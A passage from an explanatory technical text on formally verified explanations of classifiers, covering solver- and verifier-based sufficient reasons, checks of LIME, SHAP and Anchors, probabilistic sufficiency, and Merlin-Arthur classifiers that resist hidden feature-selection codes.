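where $y$ is the output. If $a=-3$, for instance, the only solution is $y=0$ and $s=3$. Everything here is linear except the choice between $y=0$ and $s=0$, and mixed-integer solvers are designed for this combination. The difficulty is that 20 units can have up to $2^{20}$ combinations of choices.

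Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features. With the better solver, the average time per explanation was under a second on every dataset. But the explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average, and on nine of the datasets at least one prediction needed every feature.

A minimal reason isn't necessarily the smallest one, and finding the smallest is much harder. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of features, and even checking one set can be hard. Within a time limit of 30 minutes per dataset, the researchers found the smallest reasons on nine datasets. These contained 53% of the features on average, only slightly less than the 58% in ordinary minimal reasons on the same datasets.

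Ignatiev and colleagues also trained four neural networks on the congressional votes and explained their decisions about a Republican whom Shih and colleagues had used as an example. The explanations needed only three to five votes, and they suggest that neural networks may generalise better than Bayesian networks. The comparison is weak evidence for this, since a classifier that ignores most votes will also have short explanations, whether or not it predicts well.

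### Checking LIME, SHAP and Anchors

Solvers can also check explanations from other methods. Many of these checks concern Anchors, a successor to LIME that returns a rule such as "if income is good and there is a guarantor, the lender approves". *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which introduced the idea, defines a rule's precision as the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same prediction. Anchors estimates this probability by sampling and looks for a short rule with high precision.

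*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, tested such rules on XGBoost models. Every path through a tree becomes a constraint, such as "if the animal has a tail, this tree contributes −0.0547". Other constraints add up the contributions for each class.

One small model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors attributed this to the animal having no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The solver found a larger set of features that guarantees the prediction "reptile": no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

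On two of the five datasets, the solver found counterexamples to more than 99% of the Anchors explanations, and on two others it found them for more than 80%. Ignatiev's overview *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020) covers further work of this kind, which also tested SHAP. For three of the datasets, the table gives the share of explanations for which the solver found a counterexample.

| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
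|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Reoffending | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |

These figures show that the top features can't be assumed to be the whole reason for a decision, but they don't show that LIME and SHAP computed the wrong scores. Neither method is meant to guarantee that its top features are sufficient. The result also depends on how the tester turns the scores into a set of features, since a larger set is more likely to pass. Anchors comes closer to guaranteeing sufficiency, but it aims for high precision rather than certainty, and a rule counts as incorrect here even if it fails for only one input in a million.

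Some counterexamples may be combinations of values that never occur. The toad is a real counterexample, but the percentages don't separate real ones from impossible ones.

The solver can add features to an insufficient explanation until it is sufficient, and remove unnecessary features from one that is already sufficient. In the 2019 tests, this generally took about as long as running LIME or Anchors.

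### Proofs for larger neural networks

For larger networks, researchers replace the general solver with a neural network verifier, the kind of tool that Boetius and colleagues use to bound Shapley values. To test whether some features are sufficient, the verifier fixes their values, lets every other feature vary within a range, and calculates the range of each class's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the prediction can't change, so the fixed features are sufficient.

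VeriX, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a verifier to explain image classifiers. It lets the free pixels vary only within a small distance of their original values, which makes the proofs easier. It starts with the pixels the network is least sensitive to, which usually gives a shorter reason because the verifier can free many of them before the prediction could change.

This approach needs about one proof per pixel, and each proof can be slow. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed it up by running most of the proofs on a smaller network. They remove units that behave alike and replace their effect on the next layer with a range wide enough to cover anything those units could output. The smaller network's output ranges therefore always contain the original network's outputs, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network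 is also sufficient for the original.

However, the wider ranges can overlap even when the original network's prediction is safe. If that happens, the algorithm looks for an input that seems to change the prediction and runs the original network on it. If the prediction really changes, the feature must stay. Otherwise, the algorithm restores some of the removed units and tries again.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has three features and predicts class 2. The example merges units in a simplified way that wouldn't be safe in general, but it shows how the ranges change.

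| Free features | Network | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | proved |
| First | three units merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | proved |
| First and second | three units merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| First and second | two units merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | proved |

The third feature alone is therefore sufficient, and the algorithm can prove it without using the full network.

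In the main experiments, the algorithm started with 10% of the original units and added another 10% each time it needed more precision. The networks were small by current standards, and the largest had about four million weights, judging by the layer dimensions in the paper. The table compares the new algorithm with the standard approach, used in earlier work such as VeriX, of running every proof on the original network. Bassan and colleagues measured the sizes of the reasons with time limits of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for photographs and 10,000 for traffic signs.

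| | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 7 layers of 200 units | 2 convolutional, then 128 and 64 units | 2 convolutional, then 128 units |
| Largest change allowed per pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average time, standard | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Average time, new algorithm | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Pixels in reason at time limit, standard | 409 of 784 | 449 of 1,024 | 502 of 1,024 |
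| Pixels in reason at time limit, new algorithm | 204 of 784 | 308 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

The new algorithm cut the time by 36% to 56%, but explaining a traffic sign still took almost three hours. It also found shorter reasons because it was faster. Both algorithms reach the same reason if they have enough time and use the same feature order, but the standard one had freed fewer pixels when time ran out. Every set the algorithm holds along the way is sufficient, even if it isn't yet minimal, so it can safely be stopped early.

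Minimality is harder to guarantee than sufficiency. A verifier that calculates only approximate ranges may fail to prove that a pixel can be dropped from the reason, even when no counterexample exists. If the pixel is kept, the reason is still sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

Bassan and colleagues also tested explanations from Anchors and SIS, another method that looks for sufficient features by sampling. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs. SIS did worse on all three. These explanations often failed even when the other pixels could change only slightly, which is more troubling than failing when half the image is replaced with static.

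### Why some classifiers are easier to explain

How much computation a sufficient reason takes depends mainly on how hard it is to find the worst case for the free features. The loan example is easy because a good value never hurts an applicant, so we can check whether a set is sufficient for an approval by setting every free feature to "bad" and running the classifier once. A single decision tree is also easy to check, since we only need to look at the leaves that the fixed values still allow.

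For a linear classifier, each free feature can lower the score by a known amount, whatever the others do. Let $g_i(x_i)$ be the contribution of feature $i$ to the score, and let $m$ be the distance from the applicant's score to the approval threshold. A set $S$ is sufficient for approval if

$$\sum_{i\notin S}\Bigl(g_i(x_i)-\min_v g_i(v)\Bigr)\le m.$$

To find the smallest reason, we sort the features by how far each could lower the score, then free them in order, starting with the smallest drop and stopping before the total exceeds $m$. The same method works for the university applicant after we take logarithms. Her margin is 5.8, and losing the exam, first-time status, work experience and good grades would lower it by 1.3, 2.2, 5.4 and 5.6. We can free the first two, for a total drop of 3.6, but not a third. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*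 (2020) uses an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features. It can also list further minimal reasons one by one without an exponential wait between them.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, extend the analysis to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. If every feature has a few possible values, a program can quickly find the smallest sufficient set of features by trying all the values in each curve. The search is also quick for continuous features if the curves are splines, which consist of a few simple polynomial pieces. But if a neural network computes each curve, even checking whether a set is sufficient is hard in the worst case. A deep network with one input can have exponentially many bends, so its lowest point may be hard to find.

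Features can interact in ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles, so we can't find the worst value of each one separately. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is then hard in the worst case, even if every feature has only two values. The boosted trees in the 2019 tests were still manageable.

### Allowing a few exceptions

Under strict sufficiency, a reason may have to include features that rarely matter. For example, a lender might approve everyone with a good income unless any of ten fraud flags is raised. A sufficient reason for an approval must then list good income and the absence of all ten flags. If the flags are independent and each appears on one application in a thousand, good income alone leads to approval 99% of the time. Allowing 1% of exceptions reduces the reason from 11 features to one, but an investigator might want to know about the omitted flags.

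A probabilistic sufficient reason requires only that

$$P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $z$ is a random input and $\delta$ is the share of exceptions allowed. This is the same quantity as the precision of an Anchors rule. Soft stability also allows exceptions, but it never gives the free features new values.

Allowing exceptions breaks the simple deletion algorithm, because adding a feature to the reason can lower the probability of the prediction. Suppose a lender rejects only large loans without collateral, and the four combinations of loan size and collateral are equally common. For an approved applicant with a large loan and collateral, the probability of approval is 75% if we fix nothing, 50% if we fix only the loan size, and 100% if we fix only the collateral. With a 70% threshold, an algorithm that tries to free collateral first has to keep it fixed, because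 the loan size alone gives only 50%. It then frees the loan size and returns collateral as the reason, even though fixing nothing would have met the threshold.

The probability can also be hard to calculate. According to *Additive Models Explained*, finding the exact share of inputs that keep the prediction is #P-complete for an additive classifier with yes-or-no features, even though checking strict sufficiency is quick. The strict check needs only the worst case, while finding the exact share requires counting every combination that stays above the threshold. If the model's weights are whole numbers of moderate size, a program can count them by tabulating how many combinations give each total. Otherwise, sampling can estimate the share with an error bound.

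The estimate also depends on where the samples come from. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) uses a probabilistic circuit, a model of the data that can quickly generate plausible values for the missing features given the known ones. In a test on handwritten 3s and 5s, Anchors was set to find rules with a precision of 0.95. When samples from the circuit filled in the missing pixels, the rules' average precision was 0.66 in one group of images. Part of the shortfall may arise because Anchors chose its rules using different samples. A reported precision of 95% is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it refers to.

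The circuit-based method took 45 seconds on 16 processor threads to find explanations the same size as those from Anchors, which took 454 seconds. However, the circuit-based method requires a good model of the data, which is much harder to build for large photographs than for black-and-white digits.

### Impossible inputs

A proof over every combination of values also covers combinations that never occur. In the earlier example, every real borrower was good on both income and payment record or bad on both. If the lender approves only borrowers who are good on both, proving an approval over all four combinations requires both features. If the proof covers only the two combinations that occur, either feature is sufficient by itself.

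The impossible combinations make the reason longer, but they can't make it false for real applicants, as long as the domain includes every real case. This is an important advantage over LIME and SHAP. Slack and colleagues' classifier made its LIME and SHAP explanations misleading by behaving differently on artificial records. A valid sufficient reason guarantees the same decision for every real applicant who shares the listed values, whatever the classifier does elsewhere. If race isn't listed, changing an applicant's race without changing the listed values can't change the decision, though the listed features together could still reveal race.

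Solver-based methods can exclude some impossible inputs by adding constraints. The 2019 encoding of boosted trees requires each categorical feature to take exactly one value. A lender could similarly require that no applicant has more years of work experience than years of age. But nobody can write down a complete rule for which photographs are realistic. Constraints can also exclude too much, in which case the proof doesn't cover a real applicant whose values the lender had declared impossible.

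### Long reasons and competing reasons

A reason with hundreds of pixels is difficult to read, even if it is proven sufficient. When Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, the minimal reasons contained 64% of the 784 pixels on average and took 53 seconds each to compute. Their algorithm tried to drop pixels from the reason in order from the top left to the bottom right, and in the examples they show, it kept the bottom of the image. They admit that such explanations are logically correct but give the user little idea of why the network recognised the digit.

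Starting with pixels far from the centre, or with dark pixels, produced quite different reasons for the same prediction. The deletion algorithm tends to remove the features it tries first, so a lender who wants to keep a feature out of the explanation can put it first.

Ignatiev and colleagues reply that users can ask for several reasons and can favor features they find more meaningful. This helps when there are two or three reasons, as in the loan and admissions examples, but it helps less in the Republican example, where there are 30.

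Listing only the features that appear in *every* minimal reason gives a much shorter summary. These are exactly the features that could each change the prediction on their own, so finding them takes only one proof per feature. For the loan applicant without a guarantor, they are income and payment record. With a guarantor there are none, because changing any one feature would leave her approved.

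### Proofs that cover a small region

Restricting the free features to a small region makes the proof faster, but it also changes what the reason means. For example, a lender might score applicants by adding payment record to three times income, both between 0 and 1, and approve scores of at least 2. For an applicant with 1 on both, the minimal reasons depend on how far each feature may fall.

| Largest fall allowed | Minimal sufficient reasons |
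|---|---|
| 0.5 | none of the features needed |
| 0.6 | income alone, or payment record alone |
| 1 | income alone |

With a limit of 0.5, even the lowest allowed values give a score of 2, so the empty set is sufficient and the explanation doesn't show which feature matters. With a limit of 0.6, a lender could truthfully give the payment record as the reason, although a good payment record can't secure approval for someone with no income. Reasons computed with different limits therefore aren't comparable, and one may be shorter only because the limit is smaller or the classifier is more robust.

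The radii in Bassan and colleagues' experiments were very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A change of 0.001, the radius used for CIFAR-10, is about a quarter of one step, so the region around each photograph contains no other ordinary image file. Bassan and colleagues chose this radius because the network was not very robust. Changing a pixel outside the reason by that amount won't change the prediction, but blacking it out might.

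They think the limited scale of verification restricts every method of this kind, and they expect their own to improve as verifiers do. Ignatiev and colleagues made a similar prediction in 2018, when their networks had at most 20 hidden units; the 2025 digit network had 1,400. Part of that increase came from proving a weaker statement, because the earlier proofs let each free pixel take any value, while the later ones let it change by only 0.01.

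## Training a classifier with a cooperative and an adversarial feature selector

Developers can train a classifier that sees only a few features of each case, instead of proving which features an existing network needs. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) do this in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* with three algorithms, named after a protocol from interactive proof theory. Arthur is the classifier. Merlin selects features that help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana selects features that mislead Arthur. Arthur receives one selection at a time without knowing which of the two made it, and can answer "don't know". Merlin's selection serves as the explanation.

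### Signalling with uninformative features

Earlier systems had only a classifier and a cooperative selector. The classifier receives only the features the selector chooses, so it can't use the others in its calculation. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls this "certification of exclusion". But the selector sees the whole input, so its choice of features can carry information that the features themselves don't contain.

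Suppose every picture in a dataset shows sea, sky, and either a boat or an island. The selector could reveal a patch of sea for every boat picture and a patch of sky for every island picture. The classifier would then get every picture right by answering "boat" when shown sea and "island" when shown sky. But a patch of sea is no evidence of a boat, because the island pictures contain sea too.

Real systems seem to learn such codes. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu and colleagues trained a selector and a classifier on beer reviews, most of which began by describing the beer's colour. The selections suggested that some colours had come to signal positive reviews and others negative ones. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes a plainer case from 2019,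 in which a selector that also received a predicted label learned to select a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones.

### Adding an adversary

Morgana makes the sea-and-sky code useless. Given a boat picture, it reveals the sky, and Arthur answers "island". It can also reveal the sea in any island picture to make Arthur answer "boat". Arthur does better by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to reveal part of the boat or the island instead. Morgana can't mislead Arthur in the same way, because an island picture has no boat to reveal.

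Two rates measure how well this works.

- **Completeness** is the share of cases in which Arthur gives the right class from Merlin's selection. It is unrelated to local accuracy, which some SHAP papers also call completeness.
- **Soundness** is the share of cases in which Morgana fails to make Arthur give a wrong class. "Don't know" counts as a success here.

Wäldchen and colleagues calculate both for each class and use the worse result. Neither is enough alone. For example, a classifier that always answers "don't know" has perfect soundness and zero completeness. A parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight soundness has in Arthur's training.

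Chang and colleagues had already used an adversarial selector in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), but their theory, according to Wäldchen and colleagues, assumed independent features and gave no numerical bound. Yu and colleagues instead used a second classifier as the adversary, which tries to predict the class from the features left over. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a set of four film reviews for which this approach fails. The first classifier is always right and the second does no better than chance, but each set of selected features appears equally often in positive and negative reviews.

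### From error rates to information

The main theorem concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. For one input $y$, we find all the inputs that contain the features Merlin revealed and calculate the share with the same true class as $y$. Averaging over $y$ gives

$$\Pr(M)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[P_x\bigl(c(x)=c(y)\mid M(y)\subseteq x\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $c$ is the true class and $M(y)$ is Merlin's selection. The precision of an Anchors rule is similar, but it refers to the classifier's prediction instead of the true class. If boats and islands are equally common, the sea-and-sky code has a precision of 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

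Let $\epsilon_c$ be the shortfall in completeness and $\epsilon_s$ the shortfall in soundness. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(M)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r}{1-\epsilon_c+r/B},\qquad\text{with } r=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

Here $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one, $\kappa$ measures one kind of correlation between features, and $\alpha$ compares Morgana's strength with Merlin's. If all three are 1, a completeness of 95% and a soundness of 99% guarantee an average precision of at least 94%.

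A second formula converts precision into information. With two equally common classes, someone who knows nothing about an input has one bit of uncertainty about its class. Learning that the input contains Merlin's features removes, on average, at least

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is the guaranteed precision (at least one half). For 94% this is about 0.67 bits.

These are averages, so they guarantee less about any one explanation. An average precision of 94% still allows up to 30% of the selections to have a precision of 80% or lower.

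### Correlated features

Wäldchen and colleagues explain $\kappa$, which they call the asymmetric feature correlation, with an unusual set of 14 pictures split evenly into two classes. In the first class, six pictures show one fish each, and the seventh shows six fruits. In the second class, six pictures show one fruit each, and the seventh shows all six fish.

Merlin can reveal a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Arthur then classifies 12 of the 14 pictures correctly, and Morgana can fool it only on the two crowded ones. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so the precision is only 0.5. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, completeness and soundness would both be 99%, but the precision would still be 0.5.

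In the original example $\kappa$ is 6, and the theorem gives a lower bound of 36%, which is correct but useless. If we wrongly set $\kappa$ to 1, the bound would be 71%, which is false.

Nobody knows how to calculate $\kappa$ for a realistic dataset. It can't exceed the number of selections that one input allows, but this limit is rarely helpful. If Merlin can reveal one square patch of fixed size from an MNIST digit, there are up to about 784 positions. With $\kappa=784$, $\alpha=B=1$ and a completeness of 95%, guaranteeing a precision of 85% requires Morgana to succeed on no more than about one picture in 7,400. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes more than 22,000 test pictures per class with no success by Morgana. If Merlin can reveal any set of pixels, the limit on $\kappa$ grows exponentially.

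Wäldchen argues in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) that Merlin is unlikely to exploit such correlations, because finding a suitable set of features is closely related to finding unusually dense parts of a graph, which is computationally hard. This is only partly reassuring, because a problem that is hard in general can be easy for a particular dataset, as it is for the fish and fruits.

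### How strong the adversary has to be

A measured soundness of 99% might mean that Arthur is hard to fool, or that Morgana is bad at fooling it. The theorem accounts for this with $\alpha$, which compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully for some class. Morgana's rate is how often it gets Arthur to name that class when the class is wrong, and Merlin's is how often it does so when the class is right.

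Suppose Merlin and Arthur use the sea-and-sky code perfectly, but Morgana is so weak that it finds the misleading patch in only 1% of pictures. Soundness is then 99%. Assuming $\alpha=1$ would give a guaranteed precision of 99%, but the true $\alpha$ is 0.01, for which the theorem gives 50%, the actual precision.

Giving Morgana the same algorithm as Merlin doesn't always keep $\alpha$ close to 1. In another constructed example, the first class contains images with a few nonzero pixels that add up to a fixed number. Each has a counterpart in the second class that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin can reveal all the nonzero pixels in an image from the first class. To find them in the counterpart, Morgana has to search for a set of pixels with the right total, which is NP-hard, so she can rarely exploit the fact that these features are uninformative.

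When there are few features, Morgana can try every selection. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven features out of 14, so a lender with a small application form could avoid relying on $\alpha$.

### Census records and handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether an owner could hide discrimination. They used the Adult income data, with 19,564 training and 9,826 test records. To imitate an employer who hires only men, they trained Arthur to predict each person's sex from a single revealed feature. Sex was one of the available features, but they penalised Merlin for revealing it.

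When training ignored soundness, a moderate penalty for revealing sex was enough to make Merlin hide it. Merlin instead revealed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which feature was revealed. When training included soundness, with $\gamma=0.67$, Merlin revealed sex despite the same penalty. A penalty about three times as large made Merlin hide it again, but completeness fell to 45%, so the discrimination no longer worked.

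Marital status and relationship (which includes values such as "husband") had been removed from the data. With these features restored and the larger penalty applied, completeness was 71%, mostly because Merlin revealed the relationship feature. This is consistent with the theorem, since relationship is informative about sex. An auditor would still have to recognise it as a proxy.

For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks to hide their use of the sex feature from six post-hoc explanation methods, including DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Each network predicted sex with over 98% accuracy, while the method it was trained to fool gave the sex feature little weight.

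The digit experiments tested the bound on MNIST images of 2s and 4s and of 6s and 9s. Wäldchen and colleagues estimated precision by counting the images that contained the same revealed pixels. For example, 13 images contained one selection from a 4, and all of them were 4s. The lower bound never exceeded the measured precision. It was close for large selections but far below it for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes.

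This is encouraging, but they had to assume moderate values of $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, and they tested that assumption on only two pairs of digits. Counting also becomes unreliable for detailed selections, because a selection that appears in only one image gets a precision of 100% whatever the pixels show.

Another experiment with the digits 1 to 5 showed why Morgana is necessary. Without it, Arthur's error rate stayed low even when Merlin revealed too few pixels to give much information about the digit. With Morgana, the error rate rose for small selections, as it should when there is too little evidence.

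In these experiments, Merlin knew the right answer and searched for features that would lead Arthur to it, so completeness is not the accuracy a user would get on new cases. For a new case, a user could search for evidence for each class and accept an answer only if exactly one search succeeds. If these searches are as good as Merlin's and Morgana's, this procedure fails in at most a fraction $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s$ of cases.

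### Revealing concepts instead of pixels

In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) extended the method to larger images. They first convert each image into scores for concepts. For photographs, CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, scores how well the image matches each of 10,000 words or phrases. Merlin then reveals 32 of these scores to Arthur. Merlin doesn't need the true label after training, so completeness here is ordinary accuracy.

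The table compares this with an ordinary ResNet and with a version of the original method that reveals pixels. CLEVR-Hans contains computer-generated scenes, and COCOLogic contains photographs classified by logical rules about their contents.

| Dataset | ResNet accuracy | Pixels, completeness | Concepts, completeness | Concepts, soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 100% |
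| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.87% |

Concepts work better than pixels on photographs, though the pixel version could reveal only 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 image. CLIP also learned from far more images than the ResNets did, which may explain part of the concept version's advantage over them on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic.

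Turan and colleagues caution that their soundness figures, though impressive, apply only to the Morgana they trained, not to every possible adversary. They didn't estimate $\kappa$ or $\alpha$, and they treat the theorem as motivation rather than a certificate. They suggest that $\kappa$ is at most the number of revealed concepts, which would be true if Merlin revealed one concept at a time. But the bound depends on the number of possible selections, and there are more than $10^{90}$ ways to choose 32 concepts from 10,000.

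For ImageNet, the theorem would give no useful guarantee even with $\kappa=\alpha=1$. It covers only two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply it to each class against the other 999. With a completeness of 67% for a typical class, the guaranteed precision can't exceed 67%. But 99.9% of the images belong to the other classes, so even a meaningless selection would have a precision of about 99.8%.

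Informative features can also be the wrong ones to rely on. In one version of CLEVR-Hans3, the training scenes contained a shortcut, such as a colour that happened to go with one class. The concept classifier scored 99.4% on scenes with the shortcut and 94.2% on scenes without it. Adding 105 training scenes without the shortcut raised the score on shortcut-free scenes to 97.1%.

### Limits for lenders and auditors

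A lender can't use this method to check LIME or SHAP explanations of a classifier it already has, because Arthur, like a self-explaining neural network, is a new classifier. The theorem covers only the features that Merlin reveals to Arthur. Slack and colleagues' attack has no obvious equivalent here, because Arthur decides real cases from partly hidden inputs and so can't use a harmless rule only for such inputs.

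Merlin's selection is also weaker than a sufficient reason. Another applicant who shares the features Merlin revealed could get a different decision, because Merlin might reveal different features of her application.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, for example in hiring, and that auditors could test them with their own Morgana. This would work well for a short application form, where the auditor can try every selection of features. For a larger input, the auditor's Morgana has to search about as well as the owner's Merlin, and an owner who wants to hide something has a strong incentive to choose a code that Merlin can send easily but Morgana is unlikely to find.
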